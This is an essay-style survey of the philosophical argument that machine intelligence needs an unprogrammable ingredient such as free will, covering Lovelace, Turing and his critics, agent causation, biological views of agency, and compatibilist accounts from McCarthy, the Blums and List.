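# Whether machine intelligence needs a missing ingredient, such as free will, or can arise without being designed

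## The argument and its three premises

An old argument against machine intelligence usually starts from Lovelace's dictum, a remark about computing machines that the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published in 1843. According to this argument, real intelligence needs some capacity, such as free will, insight or creativity, that nobody knows how to program, so nobody can build an intelligent machine. The main reply is that people can build, grow or train a system without understanding how it will work.

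Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Babbage lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated the account and added long notes. In *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a piece of mathematical analysis but could not discover one. She meant this to guard against exaggeration, and in the same passage she warned that people who find they have overrated something new tend to underrate it next.

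Lovelace's remark is narrower than it sounds. She thought the engine could do more than arithmetic, and might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. On her account, people had to supply the method, meaning which operations to carry out and in what order, but the engine could produce numbers that nobody had seen before. She hoped it would settle results that human calculators kept getting wrong. Her example was the motion of the Moon, for which one astronomer's calculation agreed exactly with another's on only 101 of about 295 published coefficients.

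A program is such a method, written as instructions that a machine can carry out. In the Analytical Engine, the instructions were to be patterns of holes in punched cards, an idea Babbage took from the Jacquard loom, and the same cards would work for any numbers. An electronic computer holds its instructions in memory. One instruction might be to add two stored numbers, and another to jump to a different point in the list if some number is zero, so a short list can control a very long calculation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described the ordinary way to write a program, which is to ask a person who can do the task how they do it, then translate the answer into instructions. This method, explicit design, doesn't work for the many things people can do without being able to say how.

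Digital computers are also universal, which means that one of them can imitate any other computing machine, given the right program and enough memory and time. A finite table can describe any such machine completely by listing what it does next in each of its possible states, so a computer that can follow the table can imitate the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* compares this to software on one computer simulating another. Turing applied universality to brains in a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* If a brain is a machine whose behaviour is computable, meaning that a step-by-step procedure could work it out, then some program would make an ordinary digital computer behave like a brain. He admitted that people could reasonably dispute the assumption that a brain is such a machine. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum physics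 rules out predicting such behaviour, even in theory. Turing also guessed that the computer would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. Even if the right program exists, universality doesn't help anyone find it.

People write a program that repeatedly adjusts a learned system's internal numbers in response to data or reward. These adjustments produce the procedure the system uses, which nobody wrote. The language models behind today's chatbots are learned systems.

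### The three premises

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Intelligence requires a particular capacity, such as free will, insight or creativity.
2. Nobody knows how to program that capacity.
3. Nobody can build what nobody knows how to program.

Therefore nobody can build an intelligent machine.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Lovelace's dictum is too weak to establish the third. She wrote that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to do, but the argument needs the claim that a machine can do *only* that. Turing noticed this in *Can Digital Computers Think?* He granted that the rest of her passage invites the stronger reading, but he thought the stronger claim false. Unless it breaks down, a machine does only what people order it to do, but they need not know what their orders will lead to, just as someone planting a seed need not understand germination.

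A critic has to reject only one premise, and critics differ over which. People who judge intelligence by performance reject the first, at least where the supposed ingredient is consciousness. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) recounts that John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two founders of AI research, liked Turing's approach in the 1950s because it involved no metaphysical notions of consciousness or ego. Some compatibilists reject the second premise. They hold that free will can exist even if a system's present state and the laws it follows fix everything it will do later (determinism). Some of them think choosing freely means weighing options and acting on the result, and programmers know how to write code that does this. Builders of learned systems reject the third premise. So did Turing, who wanted his discussion to allow for a working machine that its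 own engineers could not properly describe because they had developed it largely by experiment.

Free will is only one candidate for the missing capacity. Turing collected others from the critics of his day, including kindness, initiative, a sense of humour, learning from experience and doing something really new. He observed that critics seldom supported these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job and had hardly any memory. His complaint is fair against weaker versions of the argument, but not against a version that gives a reason why no machine could have the capacity. The two men who did most to provoke Turing's paper gave such reasons.

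### Hartree, Jefferson and Turing

Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, had helped to win the funding for Manchester's computing laboratory, but he disliked newspapers calling the machines electronic brains. He protested in a letter to *The Times* in November 1946. In a 1949 book he quoted Lovelace in his support, and he was apparently the first computer pioneer of the century to notice her work. According to the passage, which Gonçalves reprints in *Can machines think?*, the designer and the operator do all the thinking beforehand, and the machine follows their instructions. In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves connects the dispute between Hartree and Turing with what each man wanted computers for. Hartree wanted fast calculation for physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing was thinking of biology and cognition.

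Yet Hartree denied only that the machines then built or planned could learn. He wrote that whether someone could construct equipment that learns was "a stimulating and exciting question". Turing quoted this and said he agreed with it thoroughly. In a 1947 lecture, Turing had already conceded that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail. He asked whether they always had to, and said the aim should be a machine that could learn from experience. By the time both men spoke in a BBC radio series in May and June 1951, which Jones describes in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, they largely agreed on what existing computers did but differed over what to expect.

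Much of the disagreement with Hartree comes from the difference between claiming that nobody knows how to program intelligence and claiming that it cannot be programmed. The first claim describes present knowledge and may stop being true, so by itself it supports only the conclusion that nobody can program intelligence yet. The second is about every possible program, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs something like a proof.

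Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the stronger claim directly to Turing at a Manchester seminar on 27 October 1949. According to the minutes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Polanyi held that one can specify a machine completely but not a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that nobody could discover the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. If an outsider would fail to find the rules of a machine that certainly has them, then failing to find the rules of the mind is poor evidence that it has none. Turing's reply does not show that the mind has such rules, and Polanyi argued separately, from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof, that it does not.

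Turing completely conceded the weaker claim. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he compared programming a brain to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper or any idea what to put on it. He said that present ignorance was the wisest ground for objecting to the phrase "electronic brain". He still expected someone to find the program eventually.

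Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, raised a different kind of objection. In a lecture on 9 June 1949, he said he would not accept that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. Gonçalves recounts the exchange that followed in *The Times*, where Turing said he did not see why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and eventually compete on equal terms. But even a machine that wrote excellent sonnets would not have met Jefferson's demand if the words came from what he called "the chance fall of symbols".

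The first premise is ambiguous. A capacity may be necessary for intelligent behaviour, so that a machine without it would write bad sonnets or none. Or it may be necessary for a real mind, so that a machine without it might write superb sonnets without being conscious. Hartree was discussing what computers do and where their procedures come from, while Jefferson, at least in his famous passage, was discussing minds.

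Turing answered by imagining the sonnet-writing machine under oral examination, defending its choice of a summer's day over a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would still call its answers an easy contrivance if they stayed that good. Anyone who did, he argued, would also have to doubt that other people have minds, since we have only their behaviour to go on. This argument is less decisive than Turing made it look, because Jefferson had reasons for treating people and machines differently that did not depend on behaviour. He stressed in the same lecture that hormones affect thought and that nerve impulses are partly chemical, and other people share all of that with us. A good performance in an oral examination does not settle whether such facts matter to having a mind.

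The two readings also call for different evidence. If the capacity is supposed to be necessary for intelligent behaviour, a machine that behaves intelligently refutes the argument, because it either has the capacity or managed without it. No performance can refute the argument if the capacity is supposed to be necessary for a real mind. In that case, though, we learn little from the conclusion about what machines will be able to do. Critics can easily slide from one reading to the other. Turing remarked that people are rarely impressed by a description of how a machine could do the supposedly impossible thing, because the method must be mechanical and so strikes them as "rather base". A critic who responds like that has stopped talking about behaviour, perhaps without noticing.

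Defining a machine as something without a will leaves open whether a device could have one, since we would just need another word for any device that did. Some of Turing's contemporaries nevertheless thought the dictionary settled the matter. Gonçalves reports that a participant in the 1949 seminars quoted the Oxford dictionary's entry for "machine" against Turing. One sense in that entry contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will.

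### Playing chess and wanting to win

Chess was Turing's standard example. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he was content with it as a first test of machine intelligence until Jefferson and Polanyi raised their objections between June and December 1949. In 1946 he had written that it would be fairly easy to make a machine play a rather bad game, and that playing well takes intelligence. Nobody then knew how to program good chess, but that did not mean it was impossible. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, an explicitly designed program that searched enormous numbers of positions, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

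Polanyi dismissed chess for the opposite reason. He said a machine can play it because people can specify its rules. But the rules, which are easy to write down, only determine which moves are legal, and the machine still has to choose good ones. Still, the objection seems to have influenced Turing. Gonçalves argues that it was one reason he moved from chess to conversation, which nobody thinks has a rulebook.

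Suppose someone says that playing chess well requires wanting to win. If "wanting" means whatever makes a player pick the winning move over the losing one, and find another route when the opponent blocks the first, then Deep Blue had it and its programmers knew how they had put it there, so the second premise is false. If "wanting" means caring about the result, with pleasure at a win and misery over a blunder, then perhaps nobody knows how to program it, and Deep Blue's victory is no evidence that it wanted anything. But then the first premise fails for chess, because the machine won anyway. To keep the first premise, the critic has to say that Deep Blue was not really playing, or not really intelligent. That is the kind of claim Jefferson made, and no result on the board could confirm or refute it.

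## The case that intelligence needs free will or the agency of living things

One could argue that Deep Blue was not really playing chess, since it never chose a move. The position on the board and a program written by people determined what it would do. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, developed this idea into an argument about persons in *What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1992). He held that persons cause their own acts, whereas machines only transmit the effects of earlier causes.

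In *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1994), Bringsjord predicts that AI will keep producing machines that pass harder and harder versions of the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to converse well enough to be taken for a person. He also predicts that the attempt to build a person will fail. Free will is one of several grounds he gives for the second prediction, along with Gödel's theorem and introspection.

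### Agent causation

Bringsjord's contrast depends on agent causation, the idea that a person can make something happen without any earlier event making it happen. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, reached this idea by elimination. If one man shoots another and is responsible for it, he must have had the power both to shoot and to refrain. He had no power to refrain if a second man forced his finger onto the trigger or hypnotised him. Chisholm thought the same was true if the man's own beliefs and desires caused the shot, unless he was responsible for having them. On his view, a weak-willed man who gives in to desire is no more responsible than a badly built dam that gives way to a flood. But nobody would be responsible for a shot with no cause at all, either. Chisholm concluded that if people are ever responsible for what they do, the agent must cause some event that no other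 event causes.

Chisholm placed that event in the brain. When a man pushes a stone with a staff, the staff moves the stone, the hand moves the staff, and muscles and nerves move the hand. Near the start of this chain, the man causes an event in his brain, and nothing causes him to cause it. He doesn't have to know that he has a brain, just as he doesn't have to know which particles of air he disturbs. Chisholm thought that among inanimate things, only events cause events.

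Bringsjord applies much the same elimination to robots. Bishop (2023), reviewing an essay on whether machines could be persons in law, summarises an example from one of Bringsjord's later papers. A robot holds a ball that represents the Earth and can either keep hold of it or drop it. Bringsjord says that the robot can't make this choice from its own morality, because the people who program and control it have already decided. Adding a random element to the program doesn't help, since that element then determines what the robot does.

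Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for some of their acts.
2. Nobody is responsible for an act unless it begins with an event that the agent causes and no earlier event does.
3. Earlier events, or chance, produce everything a computer does.
4. So no computer is ever responsible for an act in the way a person is, and no computer is a person.

Some philosophers dispute even the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes Derk Pereboom's view that free will requires agent causation, but that the evidence is against anyone having it. If he is right, people lack agent causation just as computers do. Since people are intelligent, intelligence would not require it.

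Compatibilists reject the second step. That step also raises a problem about intelligence. We usually call a decision intelligent because the person made it for good reasons. But if recognising those reasons did not help to cause the decision, it is hard to see how the person decided because of them. Some defenders of agent causation accept this and say that the agent and the recognition of reasons both cause the decision, but that the reasons only make it possible or likely, never inevitable.

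This version allows for a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain an objection about luck. Leo is deciding whether to lie. He sees reasons for and against lying, and he tells the truth. Since nothing made this inevitable, he might have lied after exactly the same deliberation. The objection is that the difference between the two outcomes is then just luck. Defenders answer that the difference is Leo exercising his free will in one way or the other. They may be right, but Leo reasons equally well in both cases, so whatever he adds at the last moment does not make him a better reasoner. Agent causation therefore seems to contribute little to intelligence, even if it is necessary for responsibility.

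Chisholm himself raised another difficulty. If the agent does nothing to bring about the brain event, what do we add by saying that he caused it rather than that it merely happened? Chisholm could answer only that in one case the agent caused it and in the other he did not, and he added that causation between events is just as obscure. This comparison is only partly fair, because we can often test whether a flood broke a dam by looking at similar dams without floods. The agent is present whether he shoots or refrains, so his presence alone can't explain why he did one and not the other. *Reflections on "Free Will"* calls agent causation "almost entirely unanalyzable", though it still has defenders, including Lemos (2006) in *Flanagan and Cartesian free will*.

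The third step assumes that a computer could not be an agent cause. Chisholm gives no reason why an event in a brain can start with an agent while an event in a computer chip can't. Some philosophers argue that all causation ultimately comes from persisting things, such as electrons and oak trees, and that events are secondary. This makes agent causation less strange, but a computer is a persisting thing too, so anyone who defends it this way still has to explain why a person can be an agent cause and a computer can't.

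One argument is that a machine gets its agency from the people who made it and has none of its own. *Machine Intentions* gives the general form of such arguments, which is that anything that is an agent in its own right must have some property that no machine can have. For Bringsjord, that property is the power to cause one's own acts. In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Baker proposes a first-person perspective, which she thinks anything must have to form intentions. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* considers two versions of an android imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf, one with a human operator and one whose programmer stores the instructions and then leaves it alone. The first clearly inherits its operator's agency. If the second really behaves just like a person, we can't assume that it has no agency of its own, since that is the point in dispute.

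Bringsjord's example of a robot dropping a ball makes the programmer look more involved than programmers usually are. A programmer can decide in advance whether a robot should drop a ball, but Deep Blue's programmers did not decide its moves against Kasparov in advance, and they could not have found moves that good themselves.

Bringsjord says "never" only about moral choice and personhood, and he expects machines to keep passing harder tests. His argument would support the first premise only if nothing without agent causation could behave intelligently, and his own predictions count against that. In later work on robots he left the metaphysics aside. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015) remark in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* that if future robots behave like the androids in the film *Blade Runner*, philosophical argument of this kind will probably be idle.

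The researchers programmed a simulated robot with an obligation to help injured comrades, then gave it a virus. Whenever the robot formed the intention to help, the virus made it attack the injured person. The first version carried out the attack, and its rules for working out intentions implied that it had meant both to help and to harm. A second version could check whether its intention was the cause of what it saw itself doing, and it foiled the virus. This is a modest kind of self-control in a small, invented world, but the researchers knew how to program it, and they did so without agent causation.

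### Organisms and their own goals

Several biologists offer a different account of what makes agents special, one that needs no cause outside the ordinary course of events. An organism has to keep doing things or it dies. In *Free Agents* (2023), the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell argues that agency evolved for this reason. A bacterium that swims towards food is already doing something for its own sake, and animals with nervous systems can compare one course of action with another. On this view, what matters is the capacity to act for one's own reasons, which a machine with nothing at stake would lack. The evolutionary account does not show that people could never build a machine that must act to keep itself going, so it supports only the claim that machines do not have this capacity yet.

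Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He argues from biology, beginning with autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which fold and fit together properly only while conditions inside the cell stay right. To maintain those conditions, the cell needs a membrane containing proteins that let nutrients in and waste out, and it has to make the membrane and those proteins too. Each process depends on the others. The cell's first goal is to keep these processes going, and, as Jaeger puts it, "nobody told it to do so".

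He argues that an algorithm's goals, by contrast, always come from someone else. He includes language models because, although they learn from enormous amounts of text with little guidance, people set them the task of completing text.

Jaeger also argues that computers and cells are built differently. Engineers keep software as separate as they can from hardware, so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, the two make each other. The genome specifies enzymes, and the cell needs those enzymes to read and copy the genome. The enzymes work only when folded into the right shape, and the folding depends on conditions in the whole cell that the genome does not specify. Jaeger thinks that putting a program into a robot body does not remove this difference, because the program still runs on an ordinary computer.

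Of seven features he counts as part of general intelligence, he thinks algorithms can handle reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. He expects them to be unable to do the other four, which are using common sense, setting and adjusting goals, dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He allows that algorithms may beat people at particular tasks.

Jaeger makes this claim more strongly on some pages than on others. He writes that a language model will never set its own goals, but calls general intelligence within current methods only "extremely unlikely". He also predicts that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. The most consistent reading is that programs on digital computers will never have general intelligence, but other artificial things might someday.

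The biologist Keith Farnsworth reached a related conclusion in 2017, that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is "their lack of being a Kantian whole" (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). Kant described an organism as a thing whose parts exist for one another and produce one another. A robot's parts come from a factory, and someone else replaces them when they wear out. Farnsworth was writing about present-day robots, so a robot that made and repaired itself might not face this obstacle. His claim concerns free will, and it would take a further argument to show that current robots also lack intelligence, particularly as bacteria make and repair themselves but are not very intelligent.

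The most direct objection to all these views is that a system can intelligently pursue a goal that someone else gave it. An engineer who designs a bridge for a client did not choose the goal, but the design still takes intelligence. Although she had her own reasons for taking the job, such as the fee, a conscripted engineer might design an equally good bridge.

Jaeger can reply that his definition of general intelligence includes setting goals. He can define it that way, but "setting goals" covers two things. One is working out what to aim for along the way, as when the engineer decides that she must first test the soil, then drops one plan because the ground is too soft. Building a bridge requires this, and nothing about self-manufacture explains why a program could not do it. The other is having a final goal that nobody supplied. A machine without one might do nothing until someone gave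 it a task. That would be a real difference from an animal, but in initiative more than in ability.

A second objection is that human goals also came from outside. *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1997) describes people as "a sort of robot", a self-sustaining mechanism that natural selection designed. People didn't choose to get hungry or to mind being alone. If a goal must originate with its owner, this requirement rules out human goals as well as a machine's.

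Jaeger has a reasonable answer to this. An engineer has purposes to hand on, but natural selection is not an agent and has none. An organism's goal of staying alive arises from the way its parts maintain one another, however they came to be arranged that way. But it is hard to see why the origin of a system's goals should affect what the system can do. If an engineer designed one robot, and blind trial and error produced a physically identical one over millions of years, the two would have exactly the same abilities in the same circumstances. So if self-manufacture matters to intelligence, it must be because of something it does for the organism now, not because of how the organism's goals arose.

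### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that organisms pick out what is relevant to them, and that this is not computation. They distinguish small worlds, where someone has already defined every problem, from large worlds, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are ill-defined. Chess is a small world, while a person who comes home to find water on the kitchen floor is in a large one. She has to look at the ceiling and under the sink, and ignore the colour of the curtains and nearly everything else in the room. A programmer could write rules about what matters in a flood, but the machine would need to identify the situation as a flood and detect when the rules did not apply. Adding rules for that would raise the same problem again.

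On this view, some things matter to an organism from the start because its survival depends on them. Jaeger thinks an algorithm has no such starting point. Its instructions and data make up its entire world, so it cannot go beyond them to frame the problem differently.

This is a serious difficulty for explicit design, but it is much less clear that it is one for every possible computation. The person in the kitchen does not work through an endless list of rules either, and her brain finds the leak with limited resources. A learned system need not contain a list of rules that anyone wrote. Survival also does not explain most of what people find relevant. An experienced chess player sees at once which squares matter, though her life does not depend on the game.

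The claim about ambiguity is the easiest to check. Jaeger wrote that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, and that a purely formal system has no double meanings. Yet chatbots explain puns, and they often work out what somebody wants from a badly worded request. Jaeger would call this mimicry, because he thinks that symbols inside a computer have no meaning beyond their relations to one another. That may be a good point about meaning, but chatbots still show an ability that he said algorithms lack. A critic who replies that it isn't the real ability is making a claim about minds, not about what machines can do.

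The "not computation" part of the claim is harder to settle. Jaeger concedes that computers can simulate much of what he describes. Researchers have long produced self-copying patterns in simple simulated grids, and in some formal systems the program rewrites its own rules. But Jaeger thinks such simulations must always remain incomplete, and cites mathematical arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, Rapaport (2022) stresses that computability is a logical or mathematical notion. By that standard, showing that cells differ greatly from computers does not prove that no procedure could do what a cell or a mind does.

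Even if Rosen was right that every simulation of a cell leaves something out, the critic would still have to show that the missing part affects how intelligently a system behaves. Weather forecasts leave things out too, and many are accurate enough to use. A simulated cell makes no actual fat, but a simulated calculation gives the actual answer. If intelligence is like making fat, a computer can only imitate it. A proof or a translation seems more like the calculation, since it is just as correct whoever or whatever produced it. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends the opposite view, that psychological states literally belong only to living creatures. That may well be true of pain, but a machine can produce a correct proof without feeling any.

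### Machines without a will

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue, more firmly than anyone else in this group, that machines will never have the will to dominate or the general intelligence they would need to do it. They deny that a machine can have a will, and reason that a machine that wants nothing won't try to take control of anything. They also hold that human intelligence belongs to a complex system that mathematics can't describe well enough for a computer to reproduce it.

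A machine without a will could still pursue a goal that somebody gave it, as a guided missile does, and do so effectively enough to cause a lot of good or harm. An adequate mathematical model of the brain is necessary only if building an intelligent machine means copying a brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that every other way of producing the same abilities also fails.

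The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a much more cautious suggestion in *Nature* in 2001. He was puzzled that robots and computer simulations of life, despite years of work, still seemed so unlike living things. One possibility he raised was that our models of living matter omit something nobody has yet imagined. He compared this to simulating falling objects without giving them mass. The objects might fall convincingly, and the mistake would show only when they collided. The missing ingredient need not be mysterious, or impossible to program once found, so Brooks's suggestion implies at most that machines lack it for now.

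Brooks did not say what the missing ingredient was, which makes his suggestion hard to test. He also listed more ordinary explanations for the disappointing results, including wrong settings, overly simple models and too little computing power. Later progress in machine intelligence supports these explanations. Larger models and more computing power have made machines far better at conversation and reasoning, without anyone first discovering a new principle of living matter. Brooks may still be right about life, which was his main subject.

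## The case that a machine can have free will

Turing discussed free will towards the end of his 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet a computer's program determines everything it does. He suggested two ways to reconcile these facts. People's feeling of free will might be an illusion, or they might really have free will but show no sign of it in their behaviour. In the second case, even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would be "a mere sham". Turing did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

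Neither possibility helps the argument if the first premise is about intelligent behaviour. If free will is an illusion, people are intelligent without it. If it is real but never shows in behaviour, a machine without it could behave exactly as a person does. Jefferson might have welcomed the second possibility, since he cared about what caused the sonnet to be written.

Whichever possibility is right, Turing thought, a machine that imitates a brain must at least appear to have free will. Its behaviour could depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, whose atoms decay at moments nobody knows how to predict. He did not think this was necessary, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. Computers now do this routinely with a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a long series of numbers with no obvious pattern from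 a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same series, so the computer remains deterministic. Turing did not expect a random element to make a machine think, but he thought it suggested what a successful machine would be like. Its programmers would not always know what it was about to do, and they should be pleased when it surprised them, as a teacher is pleased when a pupil does something nobody explicitly taught.

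Turing did not mention a third possibility, that compatibilists are right and both people and machines can really have free will. In the survey of philosophers reported in PhilPeople's *Free will* (2020), about 59% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. About 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, and 11% thought there is no free will. A compatibilist can still deny that machines have free will, but not just because a program determines what they do.

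### McCarthy's procedure

The AI pioneer John McCarthy thought that the basic form of free will was simple enough to program. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, described it as a procedure:

1. List the available actions.
2. Work out what would result from each.
3. Do the one with the result you prefer.

His example is a man called greedy John, who has two actions to choose from. The first would leave him with $2 million and the second with $1 million, and John always prefers the situation in which he is richer. McCarthy wrote the rule for choosing in a logical notation. Slightly simplified, it is:

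Choose(John, A1, A2, S) = A1 if John prefers Result(A1, S) to Result(A2, S); otherwise A2.

Here S is John's present situation, and Result(A1, S) is the situation that would result if he did A1. The two sums of money and John's preference together imply that he does A1.

Nothing in this is random, but John needs two possible futures to compare. The statements about what would result from A1 and from A2 leave open which of them he will do, and only the rule for choosing determines it. McCarthy thought the sensation of free will arises when a system can also observe and report on this stage of its own decision. The simple kind of free will doesn't require that ability.

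By McCarthy's definition, whether a system has free will depends on how it chooses its actions. A typical program for noughts and crosses considers its possible moves and their consequences. A programmer could replace it with a table that gives the right move for every position. The two programs would play identically, but only the first would have free will. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces, though a table for the whole game would be impossibly large. So a system's free will may not show in its behaviour, much as Turing suggested, but it isn't mysterious, because anyone can check for it by reading the program.

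The definition excludes most of what animals do and a good deal of what people do. McCarthy doubted that a frog compares catching a fly with not catching it. People often practise a skill so that they can react without comparing options, which is slow. He suggested an experiment to find out whether apes compare consequences. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize then bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. There are 64 ways to set the baffles. If an ape practised with 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, researchers could reasonably conclude that it could predict where the prize would go. They could use similar tests on learned systems, since nobody wrote the procedures those systems use.

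McCarthy (2000) had already defined a sense of "can" for deterministic machines, which offers a reply to the possible objection that John could never have done anything except A1. In this sense, part of a machine can bring about a result if disconnecting its output wires and sending some other signals along them would produce that result. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and can only go up. Part A signals it to add 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, while part C could add to the counter but never does. The counter goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 4, so it never shows 1. Part A can make it show 1, by sending 1 at the first step, but it won't. Part C can't, because A's signal already takes the counter past 1 and C can only push it higher.

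A program that is deciding what to do needs something like this sense of "can", because it has not yet worked out what it will do. But what a person can do in this sense depends on where we imagine cutting the wires. If the cut is at his joints, he can jump over a building, since some movement of his joints would get him over it. If the cut is at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned how. McCarthy thought each of these senses was useful and that nobody should look for a single best one. That is reasonable for an engineer, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether John really could have done otherwise.

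### Machines that believe they are free

The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum take a position close to the first of Turing's two possibilities. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), they define free will as the ability to violate physics, so nothing has it, but they argue that a deterministic robot could rightly believe in its own free will.

Blum and Blum imagine a robot with many processors working at once. At every tick of a clock, the processors compete to put one small piece of information on a shared stage, and the winning piece is sent to all of them. When the robot has to move in a chess game, the winning piece might be the question of which move to make. Other processors then submit possible moves or their consequences, until the robot settles on a move. Meanwhile, the robot has the information that several moves are open to it and that it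 will make whichever it judges best. It can find out which move that will be only by doing the computation, which takes time. Blum and Blum identify the feeling of free will with this period of deliberation, and they call the choice itself the exercise of free will.

The robot can rightly believe that it has several moves to consider and that its own deliberation will decide between them, though it would be wrong to believe that it could break the laws of physics. McCarthy called this kind of choice free will, so he and the Blums disagree mostly about the word. The Blums also define whatever reaches the stage as conscious, but this definition does not show that the robot feels anything.

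Blum and Blum say that such a robot could lose its autonomy if an outside operator installed a processor that wins every competition. A similar mechanism makes Robby the Robot in the film *Forbidden Planet* seize up when he tries to do something forbidden. A threat of pain or death would not take away the robot's autonomy, because it would consider the threat and still decide for itself. Its autonomy also doesn't depend on true randomness. The original design uses random numbers, but Blum and Blum replace these with a pseudorandom generator for a deterministic world.

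### List's three conditions

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a person consists of trillions of cells, each a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient. If people have free will, then being made of mechanical parts can't by itself rule it out for a machine. Dennett thought the kinds of free will worth wanting are abilities, such as foreseeing and avoiding harm, that evolved because they help us cope with a complicated world.

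Dennett also proposed a test for agency. We take the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. If we can make a great many useful predictions this way, the thing is an agent by his definition.

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, builds on this work. He worries that Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on whoever is doing the interpreting. For List, success with the intentional stance is evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive without being what makes them able to. He proposes that something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

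1. Intentional agency: it acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there is more than one course of action it could take.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how they should be or a ranking of ways they could be. Neither has to be conscious.

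Dennett sometimes dropped the second condition, that the agent could have done otherwise. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Catholic Church, but Dennett thought he acted freely. List replies that Luther could have withdrawn the criticism, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

For the third condition, List uses two tests. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Her intention to vote yes made the difference if both of these are true:

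1. If she had not had the intention, she would not have raised her arm.
2. If she had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would also have raised her arm.

The exact state of her brain at that moment fails the first test. If one neuron had fired slightly later, her brain would have been in a different state, but her arm would still have gone up. So her intention explains the vote better than the brain state does, even though the brain state physically embodied the intention. The same reasoning applies to a computer, where the exact pattern of electrical charges in memory takes the place of the brain state.

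### How a deterministic system could do otherwise

The second condition looks impossible to meet if determinism is true. Many compatibilists say that "she could have done otherwise" only means that she would have if she had tried. List (2012) finds this too weak in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*. Someone with a deep enough obsession might never be able to try, even if she would have succeeded had she tried. McCarthy's "can" has the same weakness, because we can imagine sending different signals along the wires of a machine that could never send them itself.

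List wants the other action to be really possible. He gets this result by describing the same world at two levels. A full physical description covers every particle. A description of an agent covers what she wants and believes and what is around her, so many different physical states fit it equally well. Suppose that Ann is at a café counter, and that the laws of physics allow only one next state for each physical state:

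| Physical state now | Ann's state now | Physical state next | What Ann does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants a hot drink; tea and coffee available | 6 | Orders tea |
| 2 | Wants a hot drink; tea and coffee available | 7 | Orders tea |
| 3 | Wants a hot drink; tea and coffee available | 8 | Orders coffee |
| 4 | Wants a hot drink; only tea available | 9 | Orders tea |
| 5 | Wants a hot drink; only tea available | 10 | Orders tea |

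Each physical state has only one possible outcome. State 1 always leads to state 6, and state 3 always leads to state 8. But Ann is in the same state, as an agent, in the first three rows, and that state can lead to either tea or coffee, so both are possible for her in List's sense. In the last two rows, she can order only tea. List's own model follows a system over several periods but works the same way.

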